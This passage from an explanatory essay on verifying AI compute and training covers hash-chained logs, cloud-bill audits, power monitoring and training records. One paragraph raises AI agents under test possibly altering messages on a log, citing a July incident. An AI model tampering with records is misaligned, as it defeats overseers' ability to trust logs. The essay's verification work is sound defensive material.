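A developer can make its log much harder to alter by including in each entry a hash of the previous ones. Changing an old entry then invalidates every later one, as *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) explains. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the developer also has to deposit the latest hash regularly with somebody else, such as a regulator or a timestamping service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several services that could hold these deposits, each of which requires trusting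 whoever runs it.

Depositing a hash of the log commits the developer to its contents without revealing them, and reduces the need for surprise visits. Suppose a developer deposits a hash every hour and the regulator gives it eight weeks' notice of an inspection. The developer can't use those weeks to rewrite last month's log, because the new version wouldn't match the deposited hashes. If the inspector also chooses which jobs and chips to check only on arrival, then to hide anything the developer would have to falsify the log from the start, before knowing whether that part would be checked.

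The deposit also protects the log from tampering by the AI agents a developer is testing. With hourly hashes of the message board from OpenAI's July incident, METR could have checked whether the agents had changed any messages after the deposits.

Shavit suggests that developers also commit to the training data and settings before a run begins, so that they can't invent a matching history afterwards. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data is generated during training. The developer could deposit hashes in stages instead.

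A similar method could show which model took a test. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a system for auditing AI services, the provider publishes a hash of its model and commits to some of the model's internal calculations with every answer. An auditor can then pick answers at random and demand proof that the stated model produced them. The provider has to store about one kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word). A test with 660 attempts of a million tokens each would need about 660 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

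A commitment proves that a record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since, but not that the record was true. If the developer never logged a job, the hashes will still match. If it later deletes a file, the inspector can tell that something is missing but not what it contained. Commitments also don't help with unlisted chips, staged equipment or rehearsed interviews, so inspectors still have reasons to arrive unannounced.

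### Bills, sales and network records

To find work that a developer left out of its log, an inspector needs records that the developer doesn't control.

| Record | Who could supply it | What it helps to check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | The cloud provider | Total chip-hours the developer rented | Work on the developer's own chips |
| Chip sales and shipping records | Chip makers, server makers and customs | How many chips the developer should have | Chips that changed hands through resellers |
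| Power use | A meter the inspector controls | Whether chips were busy, and perhaps whether they were training a model | The exact amount of computing |
| Network records | A device on the data centre's outside connection | Data going in and out | Work at undeclared sites |

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours they billed. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips for 30 days, which is 36 million chip-hours. If its declared jobs and idle time account for only 34.5 million, the missing 1.5 million equal about 2,100 chips running all month, which would be hard to explain as a rounding error. But a test on eight chips for one day uses just 192 chip-hours, so it could easily go unnoticed.

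Bills are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, as at Google. When a developer rents from several providers, no single provider can add up all its bills. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information about large customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record fingerprints of all traffic between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. These fingerprints can help check declared work, but the method doesn't address undeclared chips.

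Employees can fill some of these gaps by reporting what they know. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. Keeping so many people quiet about a large secret run would be hard, especially if they could report it safely. But as AI takes over more of the work, fewer employees will know about each run.

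### Tests of power monitoring

Power use is a promising cross-check because a developer can't easily run chips without drawing current. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the patterns of permitted activity (answering prompts or sitting idle) and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson tried five ways of disguising the training. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

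This is an impressive result for one chip running a small model, but the monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating.

The method also depends on an accurate and complete recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording. They could also run some known training to see whether the monitor flags it, although this wouldn't expose every fault.

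A power meter for a whole data centre would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. Large training runs make power use rise and fall in a rhythm, since the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of training runs in simulated data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator made no attempt to hide them. Other work with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm.

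Power use is a weaker guide to how much computing took place, because the energy needed for an operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a lot of work could be hidden from an inspector who relies on power readings alone. The uncertainty shrinks greatly if the inspector can rerun the declared work and measure how much energy it needs.

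### Training records in practice

Liu and Sharma (2026) have also built a working version of the training record, described in *Training Witnesses*. Their system writes a signed entry for every training step, with fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after. It then repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the entries are true. The system is meant to let AI researchers prove which data they trained on, for example to show that they didn't train on the answers to a test.

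Liu and Sharma tried it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. If cost rises in proportion to training time, a 19% slowdown would add $19 million to a $100 million run. Shavit expected developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%.

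The checking software runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or modify it. That may be reasonable for researchers competing on a leaderboard, but it is a big assumption for a company with billions of dollars at stake. Each record also covers only one run, so it can't rule out a second, secret run.

*OVIG* (2026) reports that steps are difficult to repeat exactly on systems tuned for speed, and proposes checks that tolerate small numerical differences. Mathematical proofs of the entire calculation would avoid the problem but still take too much computation for routine use with large models.

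### Secrecy and cost

Repeating part of a training run requires the training data and weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes doing this without showing the inspector the files, on a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first hands over only hashes of the files. Later it loads the real files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, repeats some of the training and reports whether the checks succeeded.

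Security features built into modern chips could provide similar protection. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of them to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. But researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in leading companies' products. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

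Inspectors would be much cheaper. In 2023 Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of around 10^25 operations, if each checked 1,000 chips a year. That is more than twice the number of FDA inspectors who cover clinical research, but fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate leaves out the cost of the trusted clusters and of repeating parts of each run.

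### How soon inspectors could use this

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. This would require special monitoring hardware and at least one data centre that both sides had checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that logging weights on chips was one to five years away. According to Baker and colleagues, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need relatively little preparation, but many of the technical methods don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent.

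These forecasts assume governments that distrust each other and may have skilled hackers. A national regulator inspecting a domestic company has an easier job if the law lets it obtain bills from the cloud provider, question staff and punish false statements. Avellar and Grunewald selected methods that could start within about a year, including audits that compare cloud providers' job logs with their bills. Developers could also start depositing hashes of their job logs now, since this requires no new chips and reveals nothing about their models.
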